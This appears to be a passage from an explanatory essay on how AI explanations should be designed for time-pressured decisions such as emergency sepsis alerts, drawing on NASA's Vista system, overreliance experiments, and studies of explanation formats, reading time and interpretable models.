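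$$EVDI = \sum_i p(A_i \mid E,e)\,eu[A_i,\,t(E+e)] - \sum_i p(A_i \mid E)\,eu[A_i,\,t(E)]$$

Suppose 90% of doctors would treat the man after seeing only the alert, and 40% would still treat him after reading the explanation. The explanation then raises average utility from 83 to 88, half the gain a perfect reader would get. At 20 units a minute, the 16-second delay loses 5.3 units, so showing the explanation results in a net loss of 0.3 units, compared with a net gain of 4.7 for a perfect reader. If training taught more doctors about old blood samples, the same explanation could be worth showing.

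### The Vista system at Mission Control

The theory came out of the Vista project, which began in 1991. Until then, the engineers had worked from a crowded main screen and requested more tables of numbers when something looked wrong. Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe an early prototype in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*. It calculated the probability of each possible fault from live sensor readings and expanded the panel for an engine that was probably faulty. It also listed the faults twice, once by probability and once by how much harm would come from delaying a response. A likely but slow-developing fault could be first in one list and well down the other.

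The prototype's model accounted for broken sensors as well as broken engines. Experienced engineers could recognize a failed sensor when, for example, its reading rose although the quantity it measured could only fall. Horvitz and Barry built such knowledge into the model, so it gave less weight to suspicious readings. A sepsis model could likewise give less weight to an old blood sample, so the doctor would not have to notice its age.

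The next version, Vista-II, also recommended what to do. For each of the two large engines, it showed the expected utility of four actions: continuing the burn, stopping it, or switching to one of two backup arrangements. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, explains that the probabilities and utilities came from surveys of the flight controllers who monitored these burns. The engineer told the system how critical the burn was, set the fault probability at which details would appear, and could override any display the system chose. She could also set a second, higher probability at which the calculations froze, because some faults are easiest to recognize at first and later resemble something else.

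Vista-II went into service in 1993. It used expected utility to rank actions, but its displays expanded when a fault's probability passed a threshold, a simpler rule than NEVRI. In 1995 the newer measures were still planned for the next version, Vista-III. A prototype used EVRI to colour the most important readings, and Horvitz and Barry expected NASA to certify Vista-III within a year. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista, but they do not compare decisions made with and without it. The reasoning behind the theory is therefore better established than its effect on decisions.

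Horvitz and Barry acknowledged that finding the best set of readings means searching every combination, and 40 readings have more than a trillion combinations. They suggested adding one item at a time instead, or comparing the standard screen with the same screen plus one group of related readings. They also lacked good figures for how much delay and confusion extra information causes, and hoped psychologists would supply them.

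Horvitz and Barry's team found it hardest to predict what people would do. Expert trainers built a reasonable model of a trainee's beliefs by taking the full model of the engines and removing the distinctions that trainees did not yet know. But people don't always act sensibly on their beliefs, so the team had to guess how beliefs would turn into actions. Horvitz and Barry preferred the expected value of revealed information (EVRI) for live monitoring, where only experts made decisions, and saw the expected value of displayed information (EVDI) as a tool for training. Emergency departments employ both experts and trainees, so a designer of explanations for them can't assume that every reader is an expert.

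More fundamentally, all three measures depend on the computer's model being right. If the model omitted the fact that lactate rises in a standing tube, the computer would calculate that the note about the sample had no value and hide it. Horvitz and Barry wanted future systems to estimate how reliable their conclusions were and to recognize when a person was likely to know better.

### Whether people will read the explanation

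NEVRI counts benefits and drawbacks for everyone, including patients, but only the doctor has to make the effort of reading the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that people weigh this effort against what they expect to gain. Someone who receives an AI recommendation can accept it, check it or do the whole task alone. On this account, people will use an explanation if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone and if a correct answer matters enough to them. Earlier experiments often found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and the paper suggests this was because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

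In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so a careful participant could always detect the error. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in the large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. When the AI instead described the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which took far more work to follow, participants over-relied on it as much as when it gave no explanation. In an exploratory test with only 15 people, the part of the path beyond the wall appeared in blue, and none of them followed a wrong answer.

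Participants also over-relied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could give up part of their pay to have the path shown. They valued this more in medium mazes than in small ones, and they gave up about 19 more credits, out of 100, for a highlighted path than for a written one.

These results fit the account well, but none of the experiments varied the time available. By the same reasoning, a deadline should increase overreliance by making each second of checking harder to spare, unless the check is very quick. But a patient's life is a much stronger reason to check than 50 cents, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether their results apply when the stakes are high. They also note that SHAP and similar methods give only a rough idea of what influenced an output and don't necessarily show whether it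 is correct. A sepsis explanation has no sign of error as obvious as a path crossing a wall, so a doctor may expect less from checking it than the participants did.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident, in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, that people may read little of an AI's explanation. They analysed data from 283 online participants, who each judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw an explanation in the form of highlighted data, a bar chart or text. These participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

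To test whether participants read the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown it and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. Participants generally took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. They seem to have used the explanation to settle disagreements with the AI, and skipped it when the AI agreed with them.

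Skipping the explanations did not obviously hurt the participants. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, and final choices made in under two seconds were correct more often (75.1%) than those that took over 20 seconds (66.8%). People probably spent longer on harder cases, so this doesn't prove that reading the explanations was useless. Their final accuracy was also close to the AI's 73%, so they could have done about as well by following every suggestion.

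Reading for longer did not reliably help people tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. Participants who saw a text explanation took about four times as long over the final choice as those who saw no explanation. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants with no experience of AI who saw a text explanation changed their minds 76.7% of the time if the AI was right and 73.3% if it was wrong, so the text persuaded them but hardly helped them judge the suggestion. The analysis was exploratory and the participants were non-experts who faced no emergency, so the percentages may not hold for doctors. The results are still a reason not to assume, when estimating EVDI, that everyone reads and understands the explanation.

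Skipping explanations is most dangerous when the person and the AI make the same mistake. If the doctor already suspects sepsis when the alert arrives, she has little reason to read on and will miss the note about the spoiled sample, which would be worth 10 units to her because it would change her mind. A designer who knows about such a problem should address it in the recommendation itself, for example with "Repeat lactate before treating".

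### Doing without an explanation at the moment of decision

If the delay from reading an explanation does more harm than the explanation does good, a hospital could show only the alert and provide the reasons at another time. Doctors could learn in training which inputs raise the score and what can mislead the model, as pilots learn the limits of TCAS in the classroom. After the shift, a review team could examine the false alerts with all 40 attributions and without time pressure. At the bedside, the doctor would rely on the evidence that the system is usually right.

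Defenders of this approach point out that medicine already depends on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved it. A hospital should therefore test how accurate a model is at one task, use it only for that task and keep checking its results. If the hospital chose a less accurate model because it was easier to understand, patients could die from the extra errors.

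*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to give clinicians the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters promise, at least for decisions about individual patients. It recommends rigorous validation instead. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that Ghassemi also cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they got no explanation. In her view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. A warning such as "Less reliable after a seizure" takes a second or two to read. It doesn't explain the patient's score, but it may help the doctor more than a list of attributions.

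For example, Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, introduced the deep-learning system Sepsis Watch in its adult emergency department, and relied on validation and work with staff to win their trust. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Duke Health paid for the system's development, validation and introduction, and an outside institute, Data & Society, evaluated it with separate funding. This shows that a hospital can introduce an opaque model, but not that doctors notice when the model is wrong.

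Critics of unexplained advice point to the cases in which it fails. Validation can show how often a system's alerts are right overall, but not whether a particular alert is based on a spoiled blood sample. A doctor who sees only "sepsis risk: high" can accept or reject it, but has no reason to check the sample. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, starts from the position that health professionals must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a prediction.

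*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". Clinicians may prefer such systems even when a black box is more accurate, and an accurate system can't help patients if doctors ignore it, so designers have a reason to build interpretable ones. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that many explanations only approximate what the model did, but argues that they can still improve users' practical understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. That position conflicts with Ghassemi's example of people who caught fewer errors in a transparent model, but both effects can be real because an explanation might expose one kind of error and make another look reasonable.

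The defenders of validation can reply that a right to check means little to someone with no time to use it. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise doubts that clinicians in a hurry can review a program's reasons. In the case of the spoiled sample, an automatic check on the age of the blood would protect every patient, including those whose doctors never read explanations. The critics answer that hospitals can automate checks only for problems someone has foreseen. A reviewer may discover a new problem a month later and have it fixed, but some patients will already have received the wrong treatment.

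We need evidence to know how often a doctor would notice such a problem from a 16-second explanation, and arguments about aspirin or the right to check can't settle it. If the problem is already known, an automatic check is better because it takes none of the doctor's time. The case for an explanation at the bedside therefore depends on problems that nobody has foreseen, and it is only as strong as the doctor's chance of spotting them before she has to act.

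Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A sepsis alert system that leaves the decision to a doctor seems acceptable by this standard, unless she has no time to question the alerts and follows all of them, which makes the system close to autonomous in practice. A hospital can check its records for this. When only about one in seven flagged patients has sepsis, doctors who treat almost every flagged patient are probably not making the decision themselves.

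## Choosing a form that can be read quickly

The form of the explanation affects whether the doctor spots a misleading alert in 16 seconds. Even when displays give the same facts about the same patient, one may require the doctor to add up points, another to follow a branch, and a third to compare the lengths of bars.

### One alert in three forms

The table shows the sepsis alert for the man with the seizure in three forms, using invented numbers. The point score and the tree are themselves models, while the feature attribution explains the score of 78 from the larger model with 40 inputs.

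| Form | What the screen shows | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | Lactate over 2: 3 points. Pulse over 110: 2 points. Breathing rate over 22: 2 points. Temperature over 38 °C: no. Systolic (upper) blood pressure under 100: no. Total 7, alert at 5. | Finds the items that scored, decides which of them the seizure could explain, subtracts their points and compares the result with 5. |
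| Three-question tree | Lactate over 2? Yes. Systolic blood pressure under 100? No. Pulse over 110? Yes: alert. | Reads down the path, finds an answer she doubts and follows the other branch. |
| Feature attribution | Average score 43. Lactate +21, pulse +14, breathing rate +6, normal blood pressure −9, the 36 other inputs +3. This patient: 78. | Finds the longest bars, weighs the positive against the negative ones, decides which of them the seizure could explain and estimates the score without them. |

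The tree can stop early. A normal lactate would have ended it at the first question with no alert, and low blood pressure would have ended it at the second with an alert.

Suppose the doctor thinks the seizure raised the man's lactate, and wants to know whether the alert would stand without the lactate result. The point score falls from 7 to 4, below the alert level. In the tree, she changes the first answer to "no" and reaches "no alert". With the attribution, she can subtract 21 from 78 to get 57, but the model might not give that score, because SHAP's numbers are averages. Even in the version with only two inputs, hiding the lactate left a score of 55, and with 40 inputs the difference could be much larger. She would also need to know which score triggers an alert.

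If she also subtracts the points for pulse and breathing rate, which the seizure could explain too, the total is zero, and she has to look elsewhere for signs of infection.

The simpler forms lose detail. The man's temperature of 37.9 °C earns no points, but 38.1 °C would have earned some, even though the two readings mean almost the same thing. The tree treats a lactate of 2.1 the same as a lactate of 9, whereas an attribution can give the higher value a longer bar.

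Other forms require different work from the doctor. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have altered the output, such as "no alert if lactate were below 2.3". This directly answers her question about lactate but doesn't help if she doubts the pulse instead. She can quickly find highlighted words in a nurse's note, but she has to work out why they matter. A highlighted region of an X-ray leaves even more for her to work out, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute.

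When an explanation consists of similar past cases, the doctor has to find the differences that matter. If the screen shows three earlier patients and two of them had sepsis, she still needs to know whether any of the three had just had a seizure. A sentence of prose can include that connection, as in "Lactate is the main reason for this alert, but a seizure can also raise it." However, she has to read prose in order, and at four words a second, 64 words would take all 16 of her seconds.

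### How long clinicians take

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen et al., 2026) compared four explanation formats in an experiment with 22 general practitioners. The doctors used a prototype conversational diagnostic system to tell apart lung diseases that look alike, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients, choosing from three possible answers. They had up to 90 seconds to read a patient's records and then worked at their own pace through the AI's diagnosis, its recommended actions and the explanation. In half the sessions, the AI made mistakes more often.

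The times below run from the start of the AI stage to the final diagnosis. Mental load scores come from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean more effort. Trust is scored out of 5.

| Format | Correct diagnoses | Time with the more reliable AI | Time with the less reliable AI | Mental load | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 79 seconds | 107 seconds | 6.9 | 4.1 |
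| Table | 96.8% | 85 seconds | 91 seconds | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 87 seconds | 96 seconds | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 99 seconds | 113 seconds | 8.4 | 3.5 |

Format significantly affected time, mental load and trust. Flowcharts were slowest at both levels of reliability and caused the highest load, possibly because they had more boxes and paths to take in. Trees caused the lowest load.

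The trees were fastest only when the AI was reliable. When it was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer with the trees and six seconds longer with the tables, which made the tables fastest. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the AI's advice. Most sepsis alerts are false, so doctors' actual situation is closer to the test with the less reliable AI. A designer who tested these formats only with a reliable AI would choose the tree.

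Chu and colleagues found no significant effect of format on accuracy. The doctors were right at least 95% of the time with every format, so the cases were too easy to reveal much of a difference. Out of 220 diagnoses per format, the best format led to only four more correct ones than the worst. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any format was better than the AI's diagnosis alone.

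The doctors' preferences were a poor guide to speed. Highlighted text was the most popular and most trusted format, preferred by eight of the 22, but it caused the second-highest load. Only three preferred the table, which was the least trusted format but had the shortest average time. Some doctors said they liked highlighted text because they already knew it from other conversational AI systems.

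Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, timed how long clinicians took to read each explanation. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed the records of past COVID-19 patients, along with an AI's prediction of whether each patient needed admission or could go home. They saw three explanations for every patient: a SHAP chart; a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs affect each other's probabilities; and a decision tree that the program AraucanaXAI builds to imitate the model for similar patients.

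Two of the clinicians thought aloud while a researcher recorded them. Each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, between 20 and 30 seconds on a Bayesian network and over 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI tree. All three times are longer than the doctor's 16 seconds. Talking probably slowed the clinicians down, and silent readers might finish a SHAP chart in time. But the clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand, so reading it properly could take longer than the recordings suggest. Because the averages come from only two people, a designer can use them as a sign that an explanation may be too slow, but not to set a reading time.

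AraucanaXAI's trees were slow to read, which seems to conflict with the low mental load that Chu and colleagues measured for trees. But trees range from a few steps that a designer lays out to a diagram that an algorithm generates from data. Familiarity also matters. The emergency physician who thought aloud liked AraucanaXAI because its trees resembled the flowcharts he already had in mind. Emergency clinicians preferred SHAP for 44% of patients and AraucanaXAI for 36%, whereas infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72%.

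The clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions even though the explanations were understandable. They agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions, half of which were wrong, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The true rate of overreliance is uncertain because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these patients were borderline cases. The clinicians also gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, so Bergomi and colleagues could not tell whether any one explanation made overreliance worse.

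### Numbers, shapes and sentences under a deadline

Neither of these experiments limited the time for reading the explanation. *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992) reports an experiment that did limit reading time, although its displays did not explain an AI's advice. Coury and Boulette trained 20 young adults to recognize which of four states a simulated system was in from the values of four variables. Half of them saw the values as digits, while the others saw a polygon whose shape changed with the values, which let them recognize a state without reading numbers.

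After training, participants averaged 3.7 seconds with the digits and 1.8 seconds with the polygon. Coury and Boulette then gave each person time limits equal to their own average, half of it and a quarter of it.

| Time limit | Correct with digits | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% |
| Own average time | 90% | 81% |
| Half of it | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter of it | 58% | 73% |

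People answered more accurately with digits than with the polygon until the last cut in the time limit, when accuracy with digits fell by 30 percentage points. By then they did not have enough time to read the four numbers, and more than half of all errors were failures to answer. Accuracy with the polygon fell by only seven points because people could still recognize a familiar shape. The more accurate format can therefore become the worse choice when the limit is shorter than the time needed to read it, and a test with a longer limit would not show this.

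The polygon's advantage came from the clear-cut cases. Its users made the most mistakes when the values lay near the boundary between two states, where they had to look past the overall shape to a small difference in one value. The man with the seizure is this kind of case, because his readings form a pattern that suggests sepsis, but the doctor has to look past the pattern and question the lactate. Coury and Boulette recommend providing both kinds of display, because urgent situations are often also uncertain.

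The participants were healthy young people who repeated one task hundreds of times, which gave them good practice at recognizing shapes. A doctor who sees a particular kind of alert twice a week may never learn its shapes that well.

Even experts sometimes choose better with text than with graphs. Law and colleagues (2005) asked 40 doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care to read about sick babies and choose suitable actions from a list of 18. For half of the cases, they saw graphs of measurements such as heart rate over about 40 minutes. For the rest, they read descriptions of the same measurements by human experts, who reported the changes without interpreting them. The staff chose more of the appropriate actions with the text and took no longer, though most said they preferred the graphs.

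The BabyTalk project later developed software to write such descriptions. In its experiment with neonatal staff, text by human experts again led to the best decisions, while the computer's text did about as well as the graphs. The advantage of text therefore seems to depend on how well the writer selects and connects the events. BabyTalk's software is much older than today's language models, so the results for its text may not apply to theirs. The staff in both experiments also had minutes for each case, whereas the emergency doctor has seconds.

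### Reasons, recommendations or both

In the 1990s, the US Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) built a decision aid for officers who have to judge whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish command displays, which tell the officer what to do, from status displays, which show what is happening and so provide the reasons. They cite research in which people understood a system more accurately with status displays. A person who sees only a command has to infer what situation might justify it.

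The Navy's aid had six parts, each designed for a particular kind of thinking. One part, meant for decisions made within seconds, drew the aircraft's recent speed, height, course and distance as a single picture, so the officer did not have to remember earlier values and compare them with the current ones. Another compared eight features of the aircraft with those of a typical threat and marked each as a match, a mismatch or unknown. A third listed the evidence for and against each conclusion, together with the assumptions the officer would have to make to accept it.

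A sepsis explanation could use the same arrangement:

- **For sepsis:** lactate 3.4, pulse 118, breathing rate 24.
- **Against:** normal blood pressure.
- **Assumption:** the seizure did not cause the abnormal readings.

The last line shows the doctor the weak point in the alert, which she would otherwise have to find for herself. But a program can state the assumption only if its designer, or the model, has linked seizures to lactate.

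Some parts of the Navy's aid showed the officer in one place what to do and why it was time to do it. One drew a bar for each planned response, such as issuing a warning or using a jammer, to show how near the aircraft had to be for the response to work. A moving pointer marked the aircraft's position. Hutchins and colleagues report that experienced officers made significantly better decisions with the aid. They evaluated the aid as a whole, so the results don't show which of its six parts helped.

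*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated an AI's reasons from its recommendation in an experiment about treating injured children. Trauma teams have to decide quickly whether such a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers first surveyed 19 physicians. Most wanted a display to show the recommended treatment, the probability that the child needed it and the patient information behind the model's output.

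In the experiment, 35 surgeons, other physicians and advanced practice providers from six health systems made these decisions for 12 simulated patients under a time limit. They received no AI support for some patients, an AI summary of the patient's information for others, and the summary plus a recommendation for the rest. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its advice, which was occasionally wrong.

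Participants were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not produce a significant improvement. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the results do not establish that the recommendation accounted for all of the improvement. With 35 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the summary.

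Neither kind of support slowed decisions. The summary filled in as new information about the patient arrived, and some participants used it to find abnormal values and check their own reasoning. A doctor can absorb such an explanation gradually, instead of stopping to read it all at the end. Some participants valued the recommendations as a check, while others thought they lacked nuance and might bias the decision. Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that recommendations can improve decisions but may weaken collaboration and clinicians' sense of control.

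### Models that are short enough to read

A designer can also choose a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a fast-and-frugal tree, which is built for quick decisions. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question ends the process. The three-question sepsis tree has only four possible end points, while a full tree with three levels of questions has eight. Many patients need only one or two of its questions.

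The best-known medical example comes from Green and Mehr (1997), who worked with a Michigan hospital where doctors were sending most patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit. Their decision tree used one change in the heart's electrical trace, then chest pain, then a short list of other signs. On the hospital's past patients, it detected more heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms, and did at least as well as a statistical formula that required a chart of probabilities and a calculator. The sample was small, so the result is better evidence that a short tree can match these alternatives than that it usually outperforms them.

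Rudin gives a larger comparison from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, takes more than 130 factors into account. The CORELS algorithm produced three rules based only on age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The first rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of correct and false predictions.

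CORELS finds its rules by minimizing errors and length together:

$$\min_{f}\left(\frac{\text{number of cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)\right)$$

Here f is a possible list of rules, n is the number of cases in the data, and size(f) is the number of rules. The designer chooses λ, the amount of accuracy she will give up to make the list one rule shorter. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it prevents errors in at least 1% of cases. λ also sets the trade-off between accuracy and time. If a doctor needs two seconds to check each rule, the same λ means the designer will give up half a percentage point of accuracy for each second saved.

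Similar methods produce point scores. RiskSLIM, another of the algorithms Rudin describes, restricts points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizes every extra item. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is easier but tends to be less accurate. Doctors have designed hundreds of point scores by hand, but finding a good one this way is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items before he used RiskSLIM.

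Point scores are sometimes less accurate than larger models. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that predict which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. Given one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, a machine-learning model called eCART gave the first patient the higher score about 90% of the time. The NEWS point score did so 83% of the time, slightly more often than Epic's AI-based deterioration index, at 81%. Some of the researchers had developed eCART, which is a reason to want an independent test.

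Rudin also argues for readable models because people making serious decisions often know something that the model does not. With a point score, a doctor who knows that a patient had a seizure can see that no item accounts for it and adjust the total. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realize this. Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If people type in 130 factors and make a mistake in 1% of them, most forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with about one form in 20 if there are only five factors.

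She also offers a theory of why accurate short models should exist. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and when there are many, at least one is likely to be simple. Finding it can take a lot of computing and specialist knowledge, which a hospital may not have. Even a hospital that has both can't rebuild a commercial model whose workings are secret.

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images. A model can list the three blood tests that matter most, but a list of three pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that there is no clear definition of a readable model for images. Her group's solution is a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, for instance, it matches the head, throat, feathers and belly with stored examples. The network bases its answer on these similarities,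 so the matches show how it actually reached that answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were made from.

But a faithful explanation can still take too long to read. A radiologist reading one image every four seconds would not have time to inspect each pair of image parts and decide whether they were alike in a medically relevant way. The same problem can arise with simpler data. Some older algorithms produce decision trees with 200 conditions where five would do, and nobody could check such a tree at the bedside, even though every step is visible. A visible formula can even make errors harder to catch, as in the experiment Ghassemi cites.

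For a sepsis alert based on vital signs and laboratory results, a hospital should at least test a short decision tree or point score against the larger model before it pays for explanations of the larger model. If the short model is nearly as accurate, the doctor gets reasons that accurately reflect how the model works and can check them in a few seconds. If it misses many more cases of sepsis, the harm to those patients may outweigh the benefit to others from the doctor's better understanding.

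### Whether the type of explanation affects accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. In every study, people chose between fixed answers and were scored on how often they were right. Haag expressed differences in accuracy as numbers of standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

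People who had both an AI's prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with this support would beat about 70% of those without it. Most of the benefit came from the prediction. Adding an explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over the prediction alone, so the average person with both would beat about 54% of those who saw only the prediction. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because it was largest in the studies with the most serious flaws. When Haag left those studies out, the gain shrank to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

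Haag then compared three types of explanation with the AI's prediction alone.

| Type of explanation | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution showed a significant gain over the prediction alone, but the three explanation types did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough that there could still be a real difference in either direction, so the types may not be equally good. But the result undermines any claim that doctors, or people in general, decide best with one type.

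Haag explains the result with cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information matches the task. A counterfactual may help someone exploring how a model behaves but slow down someone who has to sort cases quickly. If a type of explanation helps with some tasks and hinders others, its effects partly cancel out in an average. Haag's categories are also broad. A bar chart and a highlighted X-ray both count as feature attribution, although the reader has to rank numbers in the first and inspect a picture in the second.

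For people in a hurry, the main limitation is that Haag measured accuracy and not decision time. Chu and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy among formats whose average times differed by up to 17 seconds, which is more time than the doctor has. In Coury and Boulette's study, the ranking of digits and polygons reversed when the deadline became tight enough, and an average over studies with different amounts of time could hide such a reversal. Two forms that lead to equally accurate decisions without a deadline may therefore differ greatly in usefulness in an emergency department. If the doctor can read one in ten seconds, she has six left to check it against the man's chart, but she would run out of time before finishing one that takes 17.

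## Setting the length and the order of detail

Every word, line or number in an explanation takes time to read, and for prose, reading speed gives a first estimate of that time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the emergency doctor could read about 63 words in her 16 seconds, but she would have no time to check them against the man's chart. If checking takes ten seconds, the explanation can have only about 24 words.

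Many doctors will read more slowly than this. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and at 175 the doctor would read 47 words in 16 seconds. Brysbaert found that people read fiction faster, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. Medical prose has many long words, so it probably takes longer to read than ordinary non-fiction.

Reading time also depends on the case. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) reports three experiments with highlighted text in which people took longer to respond when the text was longer. They also tended to respond more slowly when the model was less certain of its answer. An explanation short enough for a clear-cut alert may therefore be too long for a doubtful one.

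### Which details take the most time

Word counts are a poor guide to rules and numbers, because one unfamiliar term can take longer than several plain lines. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed testing such factors one at a time, with lay people and simplified tasks. They were among the team that did so in Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*

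The participants, recruited online, read about aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help them. In one version, a computer recommended food for an alien, and in the other it recommended medicine. The screen showed observations about the alien, the recommendation, and a set of rules such as "weekend and raining → sad". Participants had to judge whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

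The researchers varied the number of rules, the number of terms in each conclusion and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of new cognitive chunks, meaning concepts the participant had to learn from the explanation itself. For example, one line might define an alien who was coughing or checking the news as "windy", and a later rule would specify what to feed a windy alien. Other versions of the rule used the phrase "coughing or checking the news" instead of the new name.

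In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments but also asked participants to predict the computer's recommendation, and to say whether a recommendation would still be right or wrong if one observation were different. Excluding people who failed the practice questions, the first study had 452 participants and the second had 367. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average response time, with ranges covering the food and medicine versions.

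| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |

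New concepts took the most time. In the second study, one new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, and this effect was clear in both versions. The effect of extra lines passed that study's strict significance test in only one version.

The researchers had expected names for concepts to save time because they make the rules shorter, but participants were much slower with them. Participants may have had to find two lines, one that defined the concept and one that used it, instead of one longer line.

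Accuracy hardly changed. In the medicine version of the first study, it fell slightly with more lines and rose slightly with more new concepts. In the second study, none of the changes to the explanation significantly affected accuracy. But participants had no time limit, and the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed, so a harder explanation mostly made them slower. When the team asked people in pilot studies to answer quickly or within a limit, accuracy was much lower, because people answered as time ran out instead of leaving a question blank. Lage, Chen and colleagues expect that under a time limit, explanations that take longer to use would lead to more errors. An explanation that takes the doctor six seconds too long could therefore lead to a wrong decision.

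People generally preferred the explanations that were quicker to use. This preference may not apply to doctors, because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, the format doctors liked best was not the fastest.

The times in the table won't apply directly to a hospital either. The time per extra line differed threefold between two similar studies, and neither tested concepts that readers already knew. An emergency doctor already knows what "septic shock" means, but she would have to learn a label the designer made up, such as "instability pattern B". She could probably use "fast pulse and fast breathing" more quickly than the made-up label.

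Some questions take longer to answer than others, even with the same explanation. In the second study, participants needed 9 to 21 seconds more to work out the effect of a changed observation than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. The doctor faces a similar question when she wonders whether the alert would still appear without the lactate result. The computer can rerun the model in advance and show the answer, for example "Without lactate: no alert", which she can read in about a second.

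### Building the limit into the model

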